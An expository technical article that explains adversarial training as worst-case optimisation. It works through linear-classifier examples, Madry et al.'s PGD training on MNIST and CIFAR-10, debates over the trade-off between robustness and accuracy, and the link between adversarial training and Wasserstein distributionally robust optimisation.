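# Adversarial training as worst-case optimisation: for generalisation under distribution shift or for defence against attackers

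## Average-case and worst-case training objectives

Adversarial training fits a machine learning model to altered inputs. For each training example, an algorithm searches within set limits for the alteration that maximises the current model's loss, and the model then learns from the altered version. Researchers developed the method mostly on neural networks that classify images, after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes almost invisible to a person could make such a network misclassify an image.

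Many people use adversarial training to protect a model against an attacker who alters inputs on purpose. Others recommend it where there is no attacker, because they expect a model trained on hard inputs to cope better when its data change. For example, when a hospital replaces its scanner, the images its software receives change, but nobody chose that change to make the software fail. Whether adversarial training suits both situations depends on what it optimises, and an example with two numbers is enough to show most of the mathematics.

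### Loss, risk and the average

Ordinary training minimises an average. Take a spam filter, an example from Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*. The input x records how often certain keywords occur in an email, and the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for a legitimate message. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on one such pair. The risk is the expected loss over the distribution D that the emails come from:

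risk(θ) = E[L(θ, x, y)] for (x, y) from D

Nobody has access to D, so people minimise the average loss on the N labelled emails they have. This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The difference between the risk and the training average is usually called the generalisation gap (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*). If future emails are independent draws from the same D, and the model is not too flexible for the amount of data, the gap should be small.

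That reasoning holds only if D is the same in training and in use. If the company opens an office in Brazil, the average loss on its old emails no longer estimates the average loss on the emails it now receives. Even if D stays the same, the average loss can be low while the loss is very large at inputs close to the training examples, as long as those inputs almost never occur by chance.

"Generalisation" can mean doing well on fresh examples from D or on examples from another distribution. A model can do well on fresh examples from D and still fail badly after a shift, so a lower error on an ordinary test set is weak evidence that the model will perform well under a shift.

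### Measuring a small alteration

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered or built to make a model err. To study such inputs systematically, researchers first define a perturbation set of allowed alterations, which usually contains every alteration δ whose size is at most some number ε.

The size of δ can be measured with different norms, so a value of ε is meaningful only if the norm is also specified. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The l2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. For example, brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 is a change with an l-infinity norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 2.8 and an l1 norm of 78.4.

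For a defender, the norm and ε are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues interpret ε as the attacker's strength. Without an attacker, ε has to be chosen on some other basis. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed using the precision of the sensor. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to smaller differences. But for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They justified this by noting that the pixels are essentially ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

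### A linear classifier with two inputs

A linear classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds the results to get the score w·x. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying the score by the true label y gives the margin, y(w·x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

Let w = (3, 1), x = (1, 1) and y = 1. The margin is 3 + 1 = 4. Now allow each coordinate of x to move by up to 0.5, an l-infinity limit of ε = 0.5. Both weights are positive, so the most harmful move lowers both coordinates, to (0.5, 0.5), and the margin falls to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The first coordinate accounts for a loss of 0.5 × 3 and the second for 0.5 × 1. In general each coordinate costs ε times the absolute value of its weight, and the total is ε times the l1 norm of w:

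worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ = 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2

The search for the most harmful allowed alteration is the inner maximisation. For a linear classifier the formula solves it in one step.

The formula also shows how adversarial training changes the choice of model. The weights (5, −1) give this point the same margin of 4 as (3, 1), so ERM on this point assigns both the same loss. But the l1 norm of (5, −1) is 6, which reduces its worst-case margin to 1, so adversarial training favours (3, 1).

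The effect on the fit depends on the loss. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the fall in margin from 4 to 2 raises the loss from about 0.018 to 0.127. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the resulting objective with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. In adversarial training the ‖w‖₁ term is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model's margins are large enough, whereas the L1 penalty does not fade. In their MNIST experiments on maxout networks, a type of neural network, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, while an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too strong and left the training error above 5%.

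The gap between worst-case and random changes grows with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs and weights of average size m, the worst alteration moves the score by 784εm. If ε is randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel with equal probability, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 28εm (28 is the square root of 784, and this assumes weights of similar size). Random noise is therefore a poor guide to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to MNIST images, and two small networks made no errors. Adversarial alterations averaging about 0.06 on the same scale made both networks misclassify every image. Linear models are also vulnerable. A logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99% under adversarial alterations with ε = 0.25.

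### The dual-norm rule

The same calculation works for any norm. Every norm has a dual, which Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, define in the standard way: the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, is the largest value w·δ can reach when δ has norm at most 1. It follows at once that

smallest y(w·(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖\*

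The dual of l-infinity is l1, which gives back the formula of the example; *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) takes that step in one line. The l2 norm is its own dual. For w = (3, 1), x = (1, 1), y = 1 and ε = 0.5 the results are:

| Norm limiting the alteration | Worst alteration | Dual norm of w | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (−0.5, −0.5) | 4 | 2 |
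| l2 | (−0.47, −0.16) | 3.16 | 2.42 |
| l1 | (−0.5, 0) | 3 | 2.5 |

The smallest alteration that brings the score to zero has a size equal to the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. In l2 that is 4/3.16, or about 1.26. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) uses "margin" for the smallest such distance over the data set. When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) proves that the most robust one has the smallest dual norm among all weights that give every training example a margin, before division, of at least 1. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) treats finding good weights as convex optimisation, which is tractable because an algorithm cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

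*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that when the average inputs of the two classes lie close together, any linear classifier with low risk must have low robustness. On such tasks, no choice of weights gives a linear classifier both good average-case and good worst-case performance.

For neural networks the rule holds only approximately. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) shows that when ε is small, the worst alteration raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input. The gradient takes the place of w. At larger ε the approximation breaks down, and the inner maximisation requires a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) carried out this search for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

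### How data change without an attacker

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model is trained on and the one it is used on. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, classify shifts by which probabilities change. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, photographs of dogs may be blurrier in use than in training, but their correct label is still "dog".

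Proportions in the data can change too. A clinic may see twice as many flu cases in winter, though each looks much like earlier flu cases. This is called label shift. The mix of groups may also change, say from mostly adult patients to mostly children. *Robust Learning* (Wong, 2022) gives the formula for group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), a method aimed at this problem. Group DRO computes the average loss within each group and minimises the largest of those averages, without needing to alter any inputs.

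A new domain is a source of data absent from training, such as sketches for a model trained only on photographs. It usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. Domain generalisation is the attempt to prepare a model for new domains using the available source domains.

Finally, the relation between input and label can change. Yang and colleagues mention a model from before 2023 that still answers "Paris Saint-Germain" when asked which team Messi plays for, after his move to Inter Miami. Training the model on rewordings of the question labelled with the old answer would only reinforce the wrong answer.

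Standard adversarial training alters each input slightly but keeps its label and the proportions of the data the same. Its objective therefore addresses only changes to inputs. It may still help with the other shifts by altering which features a model relies on, but the objective does not guarantee this.

If every new input is an old one plus a change inside the perturbation set, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the new loss, whoever or whatever caused the change. In the example, any drift of up to 0.5 per coordinate leaves a margin of at least 2. But ordinary drift need not take the worst direction or stay within the perturbation set. A drift of (+0.5, −0.5) raises the margin to 5, so guarding against the worst case gave no benefit. A drift of (−2, −2) lowers the margin to −4 and is outside the guarantee at ε = 0.5.

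### The two purposes up to 2016

Worst-case objectives are much older than neural networks, and they did not start with attackers. Mądry and colleagues trace theirs to the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s proposed choosing the procedure with the smallest maximum risk over the possible states of the world when the true state is unknown. Robust optimisation later applied similar reasoning to uncertain data. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret's 1990s work on least-squares regression with what seems to be the first proof that guarding against the worst perturbation of the data can be equivalent to penalising large weights.

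Xu and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for support vector machines, a family of classifiers that seek a large margin. They wanted robustness for both defence and generalisation, because spam senders change their messages to get past filters, and training and test data can come from different processes.

Xu and colleagues also objected that earlier robust classifiers were far too conservative, because they assumed that every training example could receive its own worst disturbance at the same time. They instead set one shared budget for the whole data set. If no linear classifier separates the data perfectly, the worst-case loss under this budget is the ordinary loss plus a term proportional to the dual norm of w. Adversarial training went back to a separate budget for each example. That makes sense against an attacker, who can tailor an alteration to each input, but it is harder to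 justify for a new scanner, which affects all the images in much the same way.

Research on adversarial examples in neural networks began with a question about how networks learn. Szegedy and colleagues, who did not discuss attackers, searched for the smallest l2 change that would make a network give an image a chosen wrong label. Many of the resulting images also fooled networks trained on a separate half of the data. They compared their search with hard-negative mining, in which a vision model is retrained on examples it gets wrong, and suggested that training on adversarial examples might improve generalisation. A small MNIST network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, against 1.6% with weight decay alone and around 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The gain appeared only when they also generated adversarial examples for the outputs of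 the network's inner layers, so it is little evidence about the effect of altering inputs alone.

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the computation the method needs by replacing the search with one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. They called the result "an effective regularizer". On a maxout network it cut the MNIST test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, about ten images in a test set of 10,000. A larger network averaged 0.782% with adversarial training and 1.14% without. On adversarial examples, the error fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. The method therefore reduced error much more on the alterations it trained on than on ordinary test images, and neither result measures performance under distribution shift.

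"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes adversarial training as an unusual form of data augmentation. People normally augment a training set with changes they expect the model to encounter, such as shifting an image sideways. Adversarial training instead uses inputs "unlikely to occur naturally" that expose flaws in the model. This could bring broad benefits if repairing a flaw in one place improves the model elsewhere, but it could also bring few, since the training effort goes into inputs that almost never occur.

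Defence against attackers became a much more prominent purpose of adversarial training after 2016, but generalisation is still a current one. Wong separates the two, placing adversarial training under worst-case robustness and natural shifts under the average case, and notes that natural shifts are often hard to write down mathematically. Yang and colleagues' 2026 survey, which focuses on models that people use as intended, lists adversarial training among the techniques for generalising to unfamiliar data. According to the survey, training on worst-case inputs makes a model's decision boundaries smoother and more stable, so the model is less sensitive to shifts in its inputs.

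For language models they cite FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that they report improves generalisation in most scenarios, whereas label smoothing did not help and simple text augmentation often did harm. But under the same heading they also describe adding noise and blur to images, which involves no search for a worst case, so their recommendation covers more than adversarial training. The explanation based on smooth boundaries also works only if the distribution shifts resemble small movements around the training inputs. Practitioners have to judge case by case whether they do, and whether adversarial training is worthwhile when they do not.

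## Madry et al.: image classifiers trained against a bounded attacker

Adversarial training is easiest to justify when somebody can alter the inputs, and Mądry and colleagues designed their 2017 method for that situation. Trained classifiers were beginning to appear in security-critical systems such as face recognition and malware detection. Many defences targeted particular known attacks, and it was hard to tell which other attacks they would stop. Mądry and colleagues first specified the guarantee they wanted, then looked for a training method that could provide it.

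### The objective

They choose the weights θ of a network to minimise

ρ(θ) = E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)], with the maximum over all δ in S and the average over (x, y) from D

S is the perturbation set. For images, Madry et al. used the l-infinity norm, so S limits how much each pixel's value can change. The inner maximisation is the task of an attacker who knows the network. E averages the worst-case losses over D, in practice over the training set, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make this average small.

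### Projected gradient descent

The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks as a function of the input, so the one-step rule for linear classifiers is not enough. Mądry and colleagues searched for the highest peak with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. One round of training on an image goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the perturbation set around the image.
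2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the perturbation set: any pixel more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the altered image, and take a descent step on the weights.

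With Π for the projection, steps 2 and 3 together are

x_new = Π(x_old + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_old, y)))

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Madry et al. used ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, with seven steps of size 2. A pixel with an original value of 100 can therefore take values from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection returns it to 108. Each weight update needs seven extra gradient computations, one per step, so training needs about eight times as many as usual.

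PGD could easily miss the highest peak in the loss. To investigate, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but their loss values were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Searches of the same kind can all miss the same peak, so the experiment is good evidence about gradient-based attackers but weaker evidence about the true maximum.

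### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst alteration changes whenever the weights change. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s explains why this can still be correct. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss over all allowed δ. If the loss is smooth in θ and a single alteration δ\* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ\*, y), with both gradients taken with respect to θ

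When the change in the weights is small enough, its effect through the shift in δ\* is negligible compared with its direct effect.

The linear classifier with w = (3, 1), x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.5 confirms this. Its worst-case margin is w·x − 0.5‖w‖₁, whose gradient with respect to w is (1 − 0.5, 1 − 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5). The gradient of an ordinary margin with respect to w is the input, so computing it at the worst altered input, (0.5, 0.5), gives the same result.

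When several alterations tie for the worst, a gradient step computed from one of them can increase the worst-case loss. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, a set of lecture slides by Cevher, gives an example with one parameter, θ. Let the loss be θδ, where the alteration δ can be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of 0 and is therefore a maximiser. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the descent step moves θ below zero and the worst-case loss goes up.

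Mądry and colleagues stated in a corollary in their appendix that a nonzero gradient at any maximiser gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* with a counterexample that holds for every learning rate.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Cevher shows that searches from different starting points usually end at clearly different alterations, as the 100,000 restarts did. But the theorem fails only at an exact tie, and clustered losses are not exact ties. With a near tie, the gradient is right for a tiny step, but a step of normal size may lower one peak and leave another higher. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a remedy proposed by Latorre and colleagues as combining the gradients from several adversarial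 examples. On CIFAR-10, the remedy raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth activation functions. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU activations and batch normalisation, both very common components, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why.

The theorem also assumes that the search finds a true maximiser. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where a point that is not a maximiser produces a gradient of zero, so training stops. Mądry and colleagues had argued that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so each step at least makes progress against an attacker confined to that region. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply but notes that the method works well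 in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training. The case for PGD training therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of network on CIFAR-10, one with layers ten times wider than the other. The table gives accuracy on the 10,000 test images, unaltered and under two attacks with ε = 8. One of the attacks is the one-step gradient-sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

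| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | One-step | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

A network trained on one-step alterations looked almost perfectly robust to them but had no robustness to PGD. It had overfitted to the narrow range of alterations that one-step attacks produce. The problem is milder at smaller ε, because the loss is close to linear and one step lands near the point PGD would find.

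Network size, or capacity, matters more in PGD training than in ordinary training. PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points in the wide network and 13.3 in the narrow one. On MNIST, very small networks classified well after ordinary training but predicted the same digit for every image after PGD training. A robust network may need a much more complicated decision boundary because the boundary has to go around a whole box of inputs for each example.

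A larger MNIST network did far better. With ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, its clean accuracy was 98.8%. A 40-step PGD attack from one starting point reduced this to 93.2%, and a 100-step attack with 20 starting points reduced it to 89.3%. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, since a stronger attack on the same network may lower it further.

Attackers without access to the network reduced its accuracy less. When Mądry and colleagues computed the alterations using a separately trained copy, accuracy stayed at or above 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

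They also found that the first layer of the MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which multiplied the image by a constant and set every value below a threshold to zero. Thresholding suits the perturbation set S because it erases small pixel changes in images that are almost entirely black and white. It would do little for a digit written at a slant or shifted to one side, and other researchers later fooled the network with alterations outside S.

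### What the guarantee covers

If ρ(θ) is small, the network resists every allowed attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, which gives a way to quantify this resistance. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. When a network misclassifies an image, that probability is at most 1/2, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. An image whose worst-case loss is below 0.69 is therefore safe from every alteration in S. If ρ(θ) is 0.07, an attacker can succeed on at most about 10% of images, because ρ(θ) is the average worst-case loss and each success adds at least 0.69 to the sum being averaged.

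This reasoning requires the true maximum. If PGD stops at a lower peak, the measured average is too small and the 10% is no longer a bound. The bound also doesn't cover perturbations outside S. Because ρ(θ) is an average of worst cases, a low value doesn't guarantee a low failure rate for every kind of image. With ten equally common classes, a failure rate of 10% could mean that the attacker always succeeds on cats and never on anything else. Like the ordinary risk, ρ(θ) can also change when D changes, for example because of a new camera.

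In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) raise a further problem that remains even when the search is perfect. The attacker wants a misclassification, but the inner maximisation looks for the highest loss, and the alteration with the highest loss may not cause a misclassification. Suppose there are ten classes, and one alteration leads the network to give the correct label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the others 0.10 each. The network is still right, with a loss of about 2.2. Another alteration leads it to give the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. The network is now wrong, but its loss is only about 0.71. A search for the highest loss would choose the first alteration and miss the successful attack.

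Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such alterations does not guarantee an improvement in robustness. That is true when worst-case losses are high, as they still are for many CIFAR-10 images. But when the worst-case loss is below 0.69, no alteration can cause an error, so the guarantee holds. For each wrong label, their method searches for the alteration that most favours that label over the correct one. It then trains on the most successful of these alterations with the usual cross-entropy loss. On CIFAR-10 it reached about the same robustness as standard adversarial training.

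### The loss of clean accuracy

If no one attacks the wide CIFAR-10 network and the kind of images it receives doesn't change, adversarial training lowers its accuracy by 7.9 points and brings no benefit. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable.

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task where robustness conflicts with accuracy. Each input has one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and a large number d of weak features. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a small mean η in the direction of the label. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all d is very informative. For example, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time.

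An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 shifts the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it, and a classifier that uses it alone is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this task any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − a has a robust accuracy of at most 19a, so one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. More data cannot help, because the best possible classifier for D relies on the weak features.

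Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, doubt that this explains the CIFAR-10 results and blame a shortage of data instead. Alterations too small to see should not change the correct label, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust ought to exist. The network is also flexible enough to fit both kinds of image, since adversarial training reaches 100% accuracy on the training images with and without alterations.

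Their example is a regression task in which nearly all inputs are whole numbers and the correct output is the nearest whole number. Ordinary training fits a straight line, which is right for nearly all inputs and takes only a few examples to learn. Adversarial training also requires the output to stay constant just to either side of each training input, so the model has to fit a staircase, which takes many more examples. The robust model had higher test error than the ordinary one with 40 examples, but lower error with 25,000. The problem is convex, so a failure of the optimiser cannot explain the higher error. When they changed the task so that the correct output was the same everywhere, the robust model was also simple, and adversarial training helped at every sample size.

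On subsets of CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean error shrank as they added data, and they expect that enough data would close it. Tsipras and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with l2 alterations. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, but reduced it when they were plentiful. On the full MNIST data set, Raghunathan and colleagues, unlike Tsipras and colleagues, saw no loss of accuracy, and they attribute the difference to how they initialised the network. The effect on clean accuracy seems to depend on the data set, its size and the alterations, so the small gains that Goodfellow and colleagues reported on MNIST are a poor basis for predicting the effect elsewhere.

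Robust self-training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. An ordinary model labels extra unlabelled inputs, and adversarial training then uses them as well. This removed most of the gap in the staircase task, and Raghunathan and colleagues cite other work in which it improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The loss may also depend on the course of training. For least-squares regression with l2 alterations, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) shows that adversarial training can approach the best ordinary model during part of training, even when it eventually settles elsewhere. The same researchers are investigating whether the learning-rate schedule can control the trade-off.

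### Robust overfitting and other perturbation sets

Raghunathan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures also show how badly robustness generalises. The network correctly classified every altered training image but only 45.8% of altered test images. Robust accuracy on test images often peaks during training and then declines while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising, a pattern called robust overfitting.

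Robey and colleagues saw no robust overfitting with their method and suspect that it comes from using cross-entropy in the inner maximisation. Other work suggests that fitting the training data perfectly need not be harmful in the first place. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, study a simplified transformer, a network that divides an image into patches. In their data one patch determines the label and the rest are noise. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the robust test error is at most

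exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

Here τ is the l2 size of the alteration allowed to each patch, ‖μ‖ is the strength of the signal, d is the dimension of a patch, SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and C is a constant. For small τ, the bound can be tiny even though the model fits its training data almost perfectly. As τ approaches ‖μ‖, the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Signal and noise are not so neatly separated in real photographs, but the formula suggests why an ε that suits one data set may be far too large for another.

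Robustness to one perturbation set often fails to carry over to others. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply once ε went just beyond the 0.3 used in training. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report a benchmark of defences meant to withstand several kinds of attack or unforeseen ones. The attacks include colour shifts, spatial distortions and simulated weather, and the best defence kept an accuracy of 3.3% against whichever attack harmed it most. They argue that defenders should plan to update their models quickly as new attacks appear. The 3.3% figure is the relevant one for security because an attacker can look for the most harmful kind of alteration, but it is too pessimistic for ordinary changes such as fog or a new lens.

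### The remaining gap in 2026

Researchers now compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied 18 CIFAR-10 networks from it. One of the most robust, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 71.07% at ε = 8/255. This is a large improvement on the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported at the same limit, especially since AutoAttack is a harder test than their 20 steps of PGD. But an attacker can still fool the network on at least 28.9% of test images with changes that do not fool people.

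Salvatore and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to a mismatch between the networks and human perception. For each class, they estimate the number of dimensions of the set of all possible images that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but photographs of any one class vary along only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measurement method. For a network with ordinary training, the set has about 3,060 dimensions, and most of the images in it look like noise to a person. A set that large fills nearly all of image space, so a photograph of a dog is always close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

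Their data fit this account, since higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions across the 18 networks. The most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions. For a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, some of the images that Salvatore and colleagues generated did look like horses, dogs or deer. They conclude that adversarial examples will persist until networks' concepts are about as low-dimensional as people's.

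The evidence that dimension affects vulnerability is weaker. Salvatore and colleagues derive this only for idealised ellipsoids, and in the real networks it is a correlation. Adversarial training could produce both the robustness and the lower dimension. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, because they are typically only 60% to 70% confident about the test images they classify correctly. This alone could make their sets look smaller.

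## Sinha et al. and Staib and Jegelka: adversarial training as optimisation over nearby distributions

Mądry and colleagues described an attacker who alters images one at a time. Their objective can also be read, without an attacker, as preparing a model for the worst data distribution within some distance of the training data. In 2017, Staib and Jegelka developed this reading in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, as did Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. Sinha and colleagues wanted robustness to covariate shift and new domains as well as to attacks. How far the mathematics supports that aim depends on how one measures the distance between distributions.

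### The Wasserstein distance

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the parameters θ that minimise

max E_Q[L(θ, x, y)], with the maximum over all distributions Q in U

U is the ambiguity set, the set of distributions the model should perform well on. Some versions of DRO only reweight the training examples, so no distribution in U contains a new input. A set based on the Wasserstein distance also includes distributions with inputs that are absent from the training data, so it can cover altered images.

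The definition starts from couplings. A coupling of D and Q is a plan for moving the probability mass of D until it is arranged like Q. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z follows D and z′ follows Q. Suppose D has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and Q has half at 0.1 and half at 1.3. One coupling moves 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 1.3, over distances of 0.1 and 0.3. Another moves 0 to 1.3 and 1 to 0.1, over distances of 1.3 and 0.9. The Wasserstein distance of order p takes the cheapest coupling:

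W_p(D, Q) = smallest value of (E[d(z, z′)^p])^(1/p) over all couplings

In the example, W₁ is 0.2 and W₂ is about 0.22. A larger p gives more weight to long moves, and W∞ is the longest move in the best plan, which is 0.3 here.

For classification, d is the norm of the change to the input if the label stays the same, and infinite if it changes. A transport plan with finite cost therefore cannot change a label, for example from cat to dog.

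### Why adversarial training is a case of DRO

Staib and Jegelka's Proposition 3.1 compares the two worst cases for a fixed model. For every p from 1 to infinity,

E[max L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε] ≤ max E_Q[L(θ, x, y)] over Q with W_p(D, Q) ≤ ε

and the two sides are equal when p is infinite. The proof is short:

1. Let T(x, y) be the input within ε of x that has the highest loss.
2. Draw examples from D and replace each x by T(x, y). The altered examples follow a distribution of their own, D_adv, whose expected loss is the left-hand side.
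3. Replacing each x by T(x, y) is one coupling of D and D_adv. It moves nothing further than ε, so its cost is at most ε. The cheapest coupling costs no more than this one, so W_p(D, D_adv) ≤ ε.
4. D_adv is therefore one of the distributions on the right-hand side, and the maximum over all of them is at least as large as its expected loss.
5. Now let p be infinite and take any Q with W∞(D, Q) ≤ ε. Some coupling turns D into Q without moving any mass further than ε. Each moved example has at most the loss of the worst alteration of the original, so the expected loss under Q is at most the left-hand side. Together with step 4, this makes the two sides equal.

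So an adversarial example is literally a sample from a worst-case distribution. Applying T to a random training example gives a random draw from D_adv, and no distribution within W∞ distance ε of D has a higher expected loss. The equality holds for every θ, so adversarial training and DRO with W∞ have the same best models. Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, reach the same result by exchanging the maximum and the average. When PGD misses the true maximum, the altered examples still come from a distribution inside the ball, but not the worst one.

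### One budget for the whole data set

When p is finite, the ball around the data is larger and the adversary stronger. For n training examples moved by distances d₁ to d_n, the limit is

(d₁^p + … + d_n^p)/n ≤ ε^p

The 2-Wasserstein constraint limits the perturbations to all the examples together, much as in Xu and colleagues' work on support vector machines. Take four inputs on a line, with ε = 0.1. The pointwise adversary of ordinary adversarial training can move each input by at most 0.1. The 2-Wasserstein adversary can move the inputs by any distances whose squares add up to at most 4 × 0.1² = 0.04, so it can move one input by 0.2 if the other three stay in place.

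| Original input | After the pointwise attack | After the 2-Wasserstein attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 75% |

A Wasserstein adversary can also move only part of an example's mass. This gives it no advantage here, and Staib and Jegelka show that in general the advantage shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The extra freedom can also strengthen attacks on real networks. Bai, He and colleagues, in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023), attacked leading CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Average accuracy was 57.66% under the standard pointwise attack and 45.46% under a 2-Wasserstein attack. The Wasserstein attack was stronger only with a loss function that ignores images the network already misclassifies. With cross-entropy, which uses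 some of the perturbation budget on those images, accuracy was 61.32%.

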